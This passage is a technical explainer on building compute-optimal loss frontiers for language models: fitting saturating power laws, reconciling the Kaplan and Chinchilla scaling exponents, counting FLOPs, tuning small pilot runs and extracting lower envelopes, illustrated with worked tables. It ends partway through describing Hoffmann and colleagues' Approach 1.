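# Building a compute-optimal frontier, fitting curves to it, and choosing which curve to extrapolate

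## What the compute-optimal frontier is and what it is used to predict

A compute-optimal frontier is a curve showing the lowest loss (prediction error) that a family of models can reach with each amount of training compute, when the developer is free to choose the model's size. Developers of large language models use such curves to forecast the loss of a model that is too expensive to train as a trial. They train many small models, record the lowest loss at each compute budget, fit a curve through those points and extrapolate it to the large model's budget. Most of the published work concerns text, but Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found curves of the same shape for images, video and mathematics problems.

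### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its loss, L, is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that did come next, averaged over a large body of text, so a lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats per token means that the right token typically had a probability of about e^(−2), or 14%.

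Three other quantities describe the training run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens in the training run. C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A simple approximation ties them together:

C = 6ND

The 6 in 6ND comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When the model processes a token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or about 4, bringing the total to about 6. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared 6ND with a full count of operations for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. The full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times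 6ND.

The approximation leaves out computation that grows with the length of text the model handles at once (its context), so Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in their survey of the field, *(Mis)Fitting*, caution that it may fail for models with very long contexts. Some models use only part of their parameters on any one token. For those, Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, count only the active parameters in N.

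### Why a fixed budget has a best model size

When C is fixed, a developer who doubles N must halve D. If the model is very small, it runs out of capacity, and more text adds little because the model cannot fully represent what it has already been shown, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning. If the model is very large, it uses up the budget after too few tokens, and most of its parameters are still undertrained. The best size is somewhere between the two.

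Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found the best model size for a given compute budget by experiment. They fixed nine budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 FLOPs, trained models of many sizes at each one, and plotted final loss against model size. Each budget gave one curve, called an isoFLOP curve because all its runs use the same compute, and each curve had a clear minimum.

They also proposed a formula for the loss at any combination of N and D, a loss surface:

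L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. In principle it is the entropy of the text, since nobody can predict the next word of a novel with certainty. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite capacity, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of data. Their sum is the reducible loss. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

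Two DeepMind models show the trade-off between model size and training data at full scale. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. On the fitted loss surface, its capacity penalty is 0.05 and its data penalty is 0.25, so most of its reducible loss comes from too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, and its predicted loss is lower by nearly 0.06 nats. As predicted, Chinchilla did better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a collection of test texts, though its training set was more than four times as large and may have contained more of the test material. Chinchilla also scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions where such leakage is less of a worry.

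### From the loss surface to the frontier

The frontier follows from the surface by ordinary calculus. Substitute D = C/(6N), so that only N is free:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

The capacity penalty falls as N grows and the data penalty rises. Plotted against log N, both are exponentials, one falling and one rising, and their sum has exactly one minimum. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying through by N gives the condition at that minimum:

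α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

In words, a 1% larger model would now remove just as much loss as the matching 1% cut in data would add. Putting D = C/(6N) back in and solving for N gives the best size, and then the best number of tokens:

N* = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The two exponents sum to 1, as they must if N times D is to grow in step with C.

The last step is to put N* and D* back into the surface. The capacity penalty becomes a constant times C to the power −αβ/(α+β), and the data penalty becomes another constant times C to the same power. They therefore add up to a single term:

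L*(C) = E + K·C^(−αβ/(α+β))

with K = (A·G^(−α) + B·G^β)·6^(αβ/(α+β)). This is a saturating power law, a power law that levels off at E. Its general form is usually written L(C) = E + A·C^(−α), and there A and α belong to the frontier and differ from the A and α of the surface. With the published constants K is about 1,071 and the frontier's exponent about 0.154, smaller than either 0.34 or 0.28. Some of each extra unit of compute has to go to parameters and some to data, so loss falls more slowly in compute than in either one alone.

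Here is the result at two budgets a thousandfold apart:

| | C = 10^21 FLOPs | C = 10^24 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Best model size, N* | 1.82 billion | 41.3 billion |
| Best number of tokens, D* | 91.4 billion | 4.04 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 50 | 98 |
| Capacity penalty | 0.289 | 0.100 |
| Data penalty | 0.350 | 0.121 |
| Loss, L* | 2.33 | 1.91 |

The tokens-per-parameter row is suspect. Chinchilla itself was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the paper's two other methods gave roughly the same ratio. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) showed that the published constants come from a fit that stopped too early. They illustrate the arithmetic here but are not suitable for sizing a model.

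The frontier's simple shape depends on the form of the surface. If the two penalties were not additive, or if either were not a power law, L*(C) would generally be a different curve. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in their frontier and left it for later work.

### What a power law looks like on logarithmic axes

If the loss floor E is zero, then log L = log K − 0.154·log C, so a plot of log loss against log compute is a straight line, which is easy to extrapolate. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a line of this kind to language models, with an exponent of about 0.050. They saw no bend at the upper end of their data, though they noted that the trend must flatten eventually.

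When E is above zero, the plot of log L against log compute bends. On the Chinchilla frontier, the magnitude of the slope falls from 0.042 at 10^21 FLOPs to 0.018 at 10^24. The bend is easy to miss over a short range of compute, but ignoring it causes large errors over a long one. A straight line that matches the frontier's height and slope at 10^21 gives a loss of 1.74 at 10^24, where the frontier gives 1.91. A little past 2×10^24, the line drops below the floor of 1.69.

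Subtracting E from the loss before taking logs makes the line straight again. The local exponent is the slope of log reducible loss against log compute, quoted here without its minus sign. A curve is a power law exactly when this exponent is the same at every scale. On the Chinchilla frontier, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times the compute.

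Nobody can measure E directly. It is estimated in the same fit as the exponent, and a slightly different E changes how straight the points look after E is subtracted. Henighan and colleagues, who introduced the terms reducible and irreducible loss in this setting, fitted an irreducible loss for most kinds of data but could not get a meaningful value for language, even with results from the largest language models of 2020.

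### Forecasting the loss and forecasting the model size

A frontier study can predict the loss achievable with a compute budget C and the best model size for that budget. People often confuse the two predictions, perhaps because both are power laws in C and come from the same runs. Li and colleagues call the first performance prediction and the second ratio optimization, and point out that a fit for the best ratio of data to parameters does not predict the loss.

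Adding 0.1 to every measured loss raises E by 0.1 but leaves N* unchanged, because the loss forecast depends on the value of the loss curve at its minimum, while the best model size depends only on where that minimum occurs.

The curve of loss against model size is also flat near its minimum. At 10^21 FLOPs, a model half or twice the best size has a loss about 0.015 nats above the minimum, and a model ten times too large or too small has a loss 0.16 to 0.18 nats above it. A rather poor estimate of the best size can therefore still give a decent forecast of the loss, but the flatness also makes it hard to locate the minimum precisely from measured losses.

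Training a model twice the best size at 10^21 FLOPs wastes about 14% of the compute, because a model of the best size could reach the same loss with that much less. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this kind of waste for Llama 3, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. Applied to the isoFLOP points that Meta published, one common method gives about 60% more training tokens than a fit of the whole loss surface does. Training on that many tokens would waste an estimated 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million.

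Early work mostly debated model size. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that the optimal model size N* grows with compute C as C^0.73. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues, in the Chinchilla paper, trained over 400 models, the largest above 16 billion parameters, and found that size and data should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each. Later work traced the disagreement mainly to how the two groups trained their small models and counted parameters. The Chinchilla result has held up well since. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) refitted the data using three ways of counting parameters, which differ by as much as 15.2%, and got about 20 tokens per parameter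 each time.

Developers of small and medium models often train them on far more data than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training. Czech and colleagues report that the largest models in a family are still often trained near the optimum. For a deliberately overtrained model, the frontier gives only a lower bound on the loss, so forecasters have to predict the loss from the full surface L(N, D).

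### Loss and abilities

Predicting what a model can do takes more than a forecast of its loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data on how task scores change as loss falls and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) instead fits benchmark accuracy directly to compute and predicts held-out runs with an average error below 3 percentage points. But those runs used at most 6.7 times more compute than the runs in the fit, and the fit leaves out runs that scored close to chance, which is where a sudden new ability would first show. Training after the main run, such as instruction tuning, can also shift task scores substantially without changing pretraining compute, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution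 of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes.

Loss is still worth forecasting. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have about equal abilities when pretrained on the same data, and the paper's own small models, which had two different architectures, followed a common trend. If this holds, a developer can rank two designs trained on the same data by loss without knowing in advance which tests either would pass.

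### The order of the work

A loss forecast starts with small training runs, which must differ in model size and data but be equally well trained. The forecaster finds the lowest loss at each compute budget, which together form the lower envelope, and each pair of compute and lowest loss becomes one frontier point. The forecaster then chooses candidate curves. The usual choice is a saturating power law, and an alternative is a second-order power law, whose local exponent changes with scale. Finally, the forecaster estimates each curve's constants by minimising a fitting loss, which measures the distance between the curve and the points and is separate from the models' own loss.

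Many settings of a curve's constants usually fit the data almost equally well. The spread of their forecasts is a first measure of the uncertainty. It tends to widen with the extrapolation distance, which is the ratio of the target's compute to the largest compute in the fit. For example, predicting a run of 10^24 FLOPs from runs of up to 10^21 FLOPs has an extrapolation distance of 1,000. Finally, the forecaster chooses among the curves, preferably by comparing their errors on larger models left out of the fit.

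Published studies often make these steps hard to check. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 state a numerical scaling law, 28 describe how they fitted the curve, and 19 provide the analysis code.

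## Training the small models so that their losses can be compared

A frontier point's loss is too high if the developer trained the model badly, and its compute is too low if the count of operations omits part of the model.

The same percentage error at every scale does little harm. If every FLOP count is 10% too low, all the points move left by the same distance on a logarithmic axis, without changing the exponent. Errors that shrink as models grow are worse, and most of the known ones do shrink. If only the small models trained badly, the frontier starts too high and falls too steeply. A straight line fitted to it on logarithmic axes will then forecast too low a loss, while a saturating power law may fit the early drop as a quick approach to a high floor and forecast too high a loss. Undercounting the compute of small runs makes the frontier too shallow instead, because it moves the low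 end to the left.

The runs also need the same training data, tokenizer and validation text, since loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Using the same validation text for every run seems to matter more than which text a developer picks. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) measured the losses of their larger models on four collections of web text. Changing the collection shifted all the losses by about the same amount and did not change the models' ranking.

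### Why two groups got 0.73 and 0.50

When compute increases a thousandfold, the best model size grows 155 times under Kaplan's exponent of 0.73, but only 32 times under the Chinchilla group's 0.50. The Chinchilla group suspected that the difference came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run, and Kaplan's group had not matched that decline to the length of each run.

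In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this by training models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two web-text datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. They started from a close copy of Kaplan's set-up and corrected one thing at a time.

| Set-up | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best size at Chinchilla's compute (RefinedWeb fit) |
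|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan's set-up | 0.835 | 0.864 | 3 trillion |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 787 billion |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 183 billion |
| Decay dropped again, optimiser tuned for each size | 0.497 | 0.518 | 77 billion |

Learning-rate decay, the suspected cause, changed the exponent by only 0.03. The output layer changed it by 0.13 to 0.17, and warmup and tuning changed it by about 0.1 each.

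The copy starts near 0.85 rather than 0.73 because Kaplan's raw fit gave an exponent of 0.88. His group knew that their batches (the amount of text processed per training step) were too large for small models, and they got 0.73 after correcting for this by calculation. Porian and colleagues roughly reproduced that figure, getting 0.717 when they tuned the optimiser but left the mistakes in the output layer and warmup uncorrected. So the oversized batches roughly account for the drop from 0.88 to 0.73, and the other two mistakes for the drop from 0.73 to 0.50.

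None of these problems showed in the quality of the fit. On RefinedWeb, the faulty copy of Kaplan's set-up produced a power law with an R² of 0.999, slightly better than the corrected version's 0.997. The number of tokens per parameter in the best models was a better clue, ranging from 8 to 1,536 in the faulty version and from 14 to 16 in the corrected one.

### Counting the compute

A language model begins with an embedding layer, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and ends with an output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Looking up a row in the table takes almost no arithmetic, but the output layer requires a full matrix multiplication. Many models use the same weights for both layers. Porian and colleagues think this sharing may be why Kaplan's group, who had a reason to leave out the embeddings, also left out the output layer's computation.

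Leaving the output layer out of the compute count makes little difference for a large model. At 901 million parameters, it understates compute by 8%. In Porian's smallest model, however, the output layer holds 94% of the weights used in arithmetic, so leaving it out understates compute by a factor of about 16.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar diagnosis mostly by algebra. If a model keeps its proportions as it grows, its embedding table grows with its width and the rest of its layers with the cube of its width. Writing M for the parameter count without embeddings, the total is

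N = M + ω·M^(1/3)

and the Chinchilla models give ω ≈ 47,500. Pearce and Song put this into the Chinchilla loss surface and looked for the best M at each budget. The answer is no longer a power law. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, their formula has the best M growing as C^0.76 for the very smallest models, about C^0.85 around 10 million parameters, and close to C^0.51 for large ones. A single power law fitted over Kaplan's range of sizes gives 0.78, or 0.74 with the original constants.

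Pearce and Song then trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters as a check. Counting all the parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. On this account, the choice of which parameters to count explains nearly all of the disagreement, more than Porian and colleagues attribute to it. The range of model sizes is probably part of the reason, since Pearce and Song's calculation includes models as small as 790 parameters, where the embeddings are far larger than the rest of the model. Porian and colleagues' estimate of how much each cause contributes is safer to rely on, because their experiments used about a thousand times more compute than Pearce and Song's and roughly matched Kaplan's budgets.

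Leaving the embeddings out of the compute also distorts a forecast of the loss. The corrected Chinchilla frontier has an exponent of 0.178. Pearce and Song simulated that frontier over Kaplan's model sizes, left the embeddings out of the compute, and fitted a power law with no irreducible loss, as Kaplan's group had done. They got an exponent of 0.069, not far from the 0.057 that Kaplan's group reported before adjusting for batch size. The power law looked like a good fit over that range.

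With the output layer included, 6ND is usually accurate enough. Its main remaining omission is attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another. In Porian's models, attention adds between 10% and 21% to the count, with no steady trend, and including it changes the final exponent only from 0.497 to 0.505. Li and colleagues saw no visible effect from using 6ND in place of a full count. The approximation becomes inaccurate when models differ a lot in shape, so McLeish and colleagues had to write their own FLOP counter for a suite that mixes very wide and very narrow models.

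How parameters are counted may matter less for predicting the loss than for predicting the best model size. Lourie and colleagues counted parameters in six ways and got a reasonable scaling law for the loss from each. But an exact count is easy to get, and the forecaster has to use the same counting method for the target run.

### Warmup, decay and cooldowns

Training normally starts with a warmup, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak. Kaplan's group used a warmup of 1.57 billion tokens for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters should finish training after about 100 million tokens, when that warmup is less than 7% complete. At small budgets, the best results in Kaplan's data came from models that were too small and trained on more text than they needed, because only those models got past the warmup. As a result, N* started too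 low and then grew too fast. Porian and colleagues set the warmup to as many tokens as the model has parameters, and the best runs then lasted at least five times as long as their warmup. A forecaster can compare run length with warmup length in any set of runs.

After the warmup, most developers have lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve that ends at about a tenth of the peak. This decay barely affects which model size is best. Pearce and Song's tiny models gave a model-size exponent of 0.49 with no decay, 0.46 with one cosine run per size, and 0.49 with six cosine runs of different lengths. But decay does lower the loss, and Porian and colleagues found that this benefit grows with compute. A frontier made from constant-rate runs can therefore give the right model sizes but losses that are too high, especially at high compute. When Lourie and colleagues added decay to their runs,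 the squared error of their loss predictions on larger models fell by 98%.

The cosine schedule takes a lot of compute for this purpose because its length has to match the length of the run. Halfway through a long cosine run, the learning rate is still high, and the loss is worse than a shorter run would have reached with the same tokens. Each run length therefore needs its own run from scratch.

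In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) tested a method that uses less compute. The developer trains each model size once at a constant learning rate, saving checkpoints (copies of the model) along the way. The developer then continues training briefly from each checkpoint while lowering the learning rate to zero. Only the losses at the end of these short runs are usable data points.

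Suppose each model size needs runs of 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter. Separate runs would use 70 tokens per parameter in total. If the cooldown takes up the last 10% of each run, the shared run has to reach only 22.5, and the four cooldown branches add 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The total is then 29.5, or 42% of what separate runs would use. Hägele and colleagues estimate on this basis that the Chinchilla experiments could have used 2.36×10^23 FLOPs instead of 5.59×10^23.

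For models of 33 to 360 million parameters, cooldowns over the last 20% of training reached almost exactly the same losses as separate cosine runs, though the peak learning rate had to be about half that of the cosine runs. The method also matched cosine for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on up to 460 billion tokens, but the only test at 8 billion parameters was short. Averaging the weights of recent checkpoints, which requires no extra training, lowered the losses of constant-rate runs, but they remained higher than the losses after a cooldown.

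In a run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown over the last 5% nearly matched a cosine schedule, but shorter runs needed a larger share. Using 5% for every run will therefore leave the shorter runs with losses that are too high. Branches from one run also share its random seed, so their errors are not independent.

### Tuning at each scale

The best learning rate and batch size change with model size. In Porian et al.'s sweep, the best batch size grew roughly as N^(2/3) and the best learning rate fell roughly as N^(−1/3). The smallest model used batches of 20 sequences and a learning rate of 0.013, and the largest used 640 sequences and 0.0024. Kaplan's fixed batch equals 256 of these sequences, so a small model trained for the best number of tokens would get only a few hundred steps. Porian et al. also had to raise β2, which controls how long the optimiser averages over past gradients, because small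 batches give noisier gradients.

Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest budgets and by very little at the largest. Before these changes, the inflated losses happened to almost cancel the effect of undercounting compute, so the loss frontier from the copy of Kaplan's set-up lies nearly on top of the final, tuned one. A plausible loss curve therefore does not show that the runs behind it were sound. Of the frontiers in the table, only the tuned one extrapolated well when fitted with a saturating power law.

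Lourie and colleagues tested how much tuning is enough by fitting scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varying the number of random configurations tried at each size. With 4 or 16 configurations, they could not see a reliable law. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

Their other measurements suggest why. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, and at 134 million parameters 28.1% did. Four random configurations would therefore all fall outside that range 72% of the time for the small model and 27% of the time for the large one. Even a configuration within the range could be off by nearly 0.3 nats per token, assuming four characters per token, and that error is far too large for a useful loss forecast.

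A full sweep at every model size usually takes too much compute, so developers often tune the small models and extrapolate the best settings to larger ones. Porian et al. used 2.04×10^20 FLOPs for their sweep, which is more than the 1.54×10^20 they used for one of their scaling experiments with a constant learning rate. They write that, in hindsight, sweeping only models of up to 57 million parameters would have given similar settings with 1.44×10^19 FLOPs.

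Published rules for setting the learning rate conflict. *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025) notes that some researchers find that the best rate falls with more data, while others find that it rises. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) offers a likely explanation. The best rate fell with data, roughly as D^(−0.25), when the batch size was fixed, but the trend reversed when the batch size was tuned together with the learning rate. A rule derived with a fixed batch size will therefore mislead a developer who tunes both, and vice versa.

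*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) fits loss against learning rate and batch size at each combination of N and D, and reports that the predicted optimum changed substantially with the validation text. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a loss formula with separate terms for batch size and number of steps. This formula can describe runs at a suboptimal batch size, which is useful when retraining them is too expensive.

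When Li and colleagues refitted their scaling law using a single learning rate for all models, without tuning it for each, the results varied dramatically with the rate chosen. The fitting loss was lowest at the rate that suited their largest model, with 1 billion parameters, which was a quarter of the best rate for their smallest. Here too, the fit looked best where the small models were known to be mistuned. A more useful warning sign than the fitting loss is that the best value found lies at the edge of the range tried.

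### How many models, and over what range

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected the losses of 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, testing each on the largest models of its family. They consider five models a safe number for a fit. Adding more helped even when the extra models were small, because one unlucky run can distort a fit to only a few models. They advise against training the same size repeatedly with different random seeds, since training a new size also uses a new seed. A few repeats at one small size are still useful for measuring the noise.

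In one review of earlier work, losses differed by up to about 3.5% between seeds, and the best achievable prediction error was typically 4%. For a loss of 2 nats, a 4% error is 0.08 nats, which is more than the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. A scaling law with that much error can rank big design changes but is too imprecise for a close forecast.

Choshen and colleagues also recommend fitting to checkpoints from the middle of training and dropping the earliest ones. For two model families, OPT and Pythia, dropping the first 10 billion tokens cut errors from above 15% to between 4% and 10%. Many small pilot runs end before 10 billion tokens, so they cannot use that threshold, but dropping roughly the first tenth of each run follows the same idea. Li and colleagues, however, found the benefit of mid-training checkpoints unreliable. These checkpoints also pose a problem for a frontier,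 because a checkpoint from the middle of a run with a cosine learning-rate schedule has a higher loss than the same compute could have achieved.

The Gemstones suite provides the best evidence on how much the choice of checkpoints matters. Its 22 models range from 50 million to 2 billion parameters and from 3 to 80 layers. McLeish and colleagues trained each on 350 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and saved over 4,000 checkpoints in total. They estimated the exponent for the best model size from different subsets, using both the lower envelope of the loss curves and a fitted loss surface.

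| Checkpoints in the fit | Exponent from the envelope | Exponent from the surface |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.458 | 0.697 |
| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| Beyond 120 billion tokens | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Half the learning rate (up to 100 billion) | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| After a cooldown (11 to 110 billion) | 0.597 | 0.699 |

The value of 0.799 arises because every checkpoint in that subset is well past the usual optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter. At 120 billion tokens, even the largest model has been trained on 60 tokens per parameter. The last two rows cover only the early part of training, so they are best compared with the second row. In that comparison, halving the learning rate barely changed the envelope's exponent, while the cooldown raised it by 0.1. Some of that increase may come from sparser data, since there were cooled checkpoints only every 10 billion tokens.

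McLeish and colleagues also tried the five-model rule on the Chinchilla data, and using only five models raised the surface exponent from 0.51 to 0.61. Five models may be enough to predict a loss to within several percent, but they are too few to determine the best model size.

A model's shape also affects its loss. For the same FLOPs, deeper Gemstones models reached lower losses, while wider ones took fewer GPU-hours to train. If the small models in a study are wide and the large ones deep, some of the improvement that seems to come from scale comes from depth. Porian and colleagues avoided this by keeping the ratio of width to depth between 32 and 64.

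Each compute budget needs models both smaller and larger than the optimal size. When Li and colleagues left out all runs with more than 18 tokens per parameter, the fit put the optimum below 18 at large budgets. When they left out the runs below 22, the fit put the optimum above 22. Removing every model above about 100 million parameters also shifted the predicted optimum considerably. Porian and colleagues doubled their budget eleven times, from 1.25×10^16 to 2.56×10^19 FLOPs. Their matched-decay experiment used seven model sizes at each budget, with between 1 and 100 tokens per parameter.

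### Spending a fixed pilot budget

The largest runs use most of the compute. If compute budgets rise in fourfold steps with the same number of runs at each, the top step uses about three quarters of the total. Adding smaller budgets therefore increases the total very little, while adding one step at the top roughly quadruples it. It makes sense to choose the largest feasible budget first and then fill in the smaller ones.

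Heavy tuning of small models takes little compute. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so 256 runs at 4 million parameters use about 6% as much compute as one run at 268 million. Lourie and colleagues recommend searching thoroughly at small sizes and tuning only lightly at large ones, where tuning matters less.

A developer can also choose the runs one at a time. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, start with a batch of the runs that need the least compute and find several curves that fit them about equally well. For each possible next run, their method estimates how much the result would reduce uncertainty about the high-compute target, including the differences between those curves' predictions, and weighs this against the compute the run would need. On 65 test problems made from existing runs, it often came close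 to the accuracy of fitting every run while using about 10% of the compute. But the method assumes the form of the curve, so it may not choose the runs that would show that form to be wrong.

*Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) saves compute differently, by dropping models that seem unlikely to reach the frontier. This is risky if the runs being compared are at different points in their schedules, because a run's loss is higher before its cooldown than it will be at the end.

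### What to record

The survey by Li and colleagues shows how often readers lack the details they would need to find such mistakes. Curve fitting and analysis code are not the only gaps. Of its 51 papers, 40 describe how the models were trained, 36 define the variables in their equations, and only 17 release the measured scores or the checkpoints. Fifteen do not explain how they counted parameters or FLOPs, the choice that moved Porian's exponent most. The survey includes a reporting checklist, and the cases above suggest these entries for the training runs:

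- width, depth, vocabulary size and context length, and whether the embedding and output layers share weights
- the parameter count with and without each of those two layers, and the formula for FLOPs
- tokens seen, any repetition of data, batch size and number of steps
- peak learning rate, warmup length in tokens and decay schedule, plus the parent run and checkpoint of every cooldown
- optimiser settings, and the loss of every configuration tried, including the bad ones
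- random seed, tokenizer, validation text and final loss, with the spread across any repeated runs
- every run or checkpoint left out of the fit, and the reason

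## Taking the lower envelope of loss across model sizes

On a plot of loss against compute, the lower envelope traces the lowest loss that any training run reached at each compute budget. Finding it only requires comparing measured losses, without a formula for how loss depends on N and D, which helps when a formula will not fit. *Abra* (2026), a study of image-generating models, reports that its six model sizes did not determine the constants of a loss surface, but the envelope still gave a best model at each budget.

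Each point on the lower envelope depends on only one or a few runs, so an error in those runs carries over into the forecast. Taking the lowest loss also favours runs whose loss is low by chance.

### The lowest loss at each shared budget

The simplest procedure needs runs that the developer planned for it:

1. Choose the model sizes, and choose compute budgets that are evenly spaced in log C.
2. At each budget, train every size N on D = C/(6N) tokens.
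3. Take the lowest final loss at each budget as the frontier point.
4. Note which size won, and flag the point if it was the smallest or largest size tried.

*How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, describes the same sweep without the flag.

The table below shows the procedure applied to simulated runs, where the correct answer is known. The losses come from a loss surface that *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) fitted to the Chinchilla runs, with E = 1.8172, A = 477.82, B = 2143.62, α = 0.3473 and β = 0.3672. Each loss includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats to represent the effect of the random seed. Frontier points are in bold.

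| Compute (FLOPs) | 100M | 400M | 1.6B | 6.4B | True frontier (best size) | Error of the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | **3.468** | 3.750 | 4.550 | 6.054 | 3.489 (80M) | −0.021 |
| 10^19 | 3.006 | **2.952** | 3.146 | 3.740 | 2.925 (262M) | +0.027 |
| 10^20 | 2.768 | 2.566 | **2.564** | 2.737 | 2.552 (856M) | +0.012 |
| 10^21 | 2.650 | 2.453 | **2.322** | 2.341 | 2.304 (2.8B) | +0.018 |
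| 10^22 | 2.656 | 2.363 | 2.190 | **2.165** | 2.140 (9.1B) | +0.025 |

At 10^20 FLOPs, the 400-million-parameter and 1.6-billion-parameter models differ in loss by only 0.002 nats, although one is four times the size of the other. If the random errors were redrawn, the smaller model would have the lower loss about 38% of the time.

In the smallest model's column, the loss rises slightly between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs, even though the model trains on ten times as much text. On the underlying surface the loss falls by 0.04, so the rise is noise. In a real sweep, a loss that rises down a column means either noise at least as large as the rise or a badly trained run.

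### When the budgets do not match

Runs collected from several projects rarely share exact budgets. One solution is to group them:

1. Divide the range of log C into bins of equal width.
2. Find the run with the lowest loss in each bin.
3. Plot that run at its own compute, and not at the centre of the bin.
4. Drop it if a cheaper run has an equal or lower loss.

The third step matters because more compute lowers the loss, so the winner tends to come from the high-compute end of its bin. Suppose each bin spans half an order of magnitude, a factor of about 3.2. On the loss surface used for the table, the reducible loss at the top of such a bin is 10% lower than at its centre. A forecaster who plots the winner at the centre could therefore make the frontier about 0.07 nats too low at 10^20 FLOPs, nearly three times the largest error in the table. Narrower bins reduce this error, but some may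 then contain only models of the wrong size, and their points will be too high.

Another solution, which doesn't use bins, is to sort the runs by compute and keep each run whose loss is lower than that of every run that used less compute. The remaining runs are the Pareto set, meaning that no other run beats any of them on both compute and loss. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) fits a frontier for insurance-pricing models to such a set, and *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) also extracts one before fitting loss against compute. The candidates can include intermediate checkpoints, as in *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

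Mediocre runs enter the Pareto set too easily. The run with the least compute always belongs to it, however high its loss, because there is no run with less compute to beat it. A run in a gap between compute budgets also gets in easily, because it only has to beat the runs that used less compute. Suppose someone adds a 400-million-parameter model trained with 3×10^20 FLOPs to the runs in the table. Without noise, its loss would be 2.489, about 0.07 above the true frontier, but it would still enter the Pareto set because the best run with less compute has a loss of 2.564.

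A convex hull removes many of these runs. On a plot of loss against log compute, it keeps only the points that a string pulled tight beneath the data would touch. The string between the frontier points at 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs passes through a loss of 2.449 at 3×10^20 FLOPs, so the added run lies above it and is dropped. This works because a saturating power law flattens steadily on such a plot, so all its points lie on the hull. With noisy losses, however, the hull selects for lucky runs even more strongly than the Pareto set does. It also hides any stretch where a real frontier gets steeper, because the string passes beneath it.

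### The envelope of whole training curves

A single run gives a loss at every step, and each step corresponds to a known amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues used all of these losses in what they call Approach 1:

1. Train each model size several times, with runs of different lengths. They used four lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest, for sizes from 70 million to 10 billion parameters.
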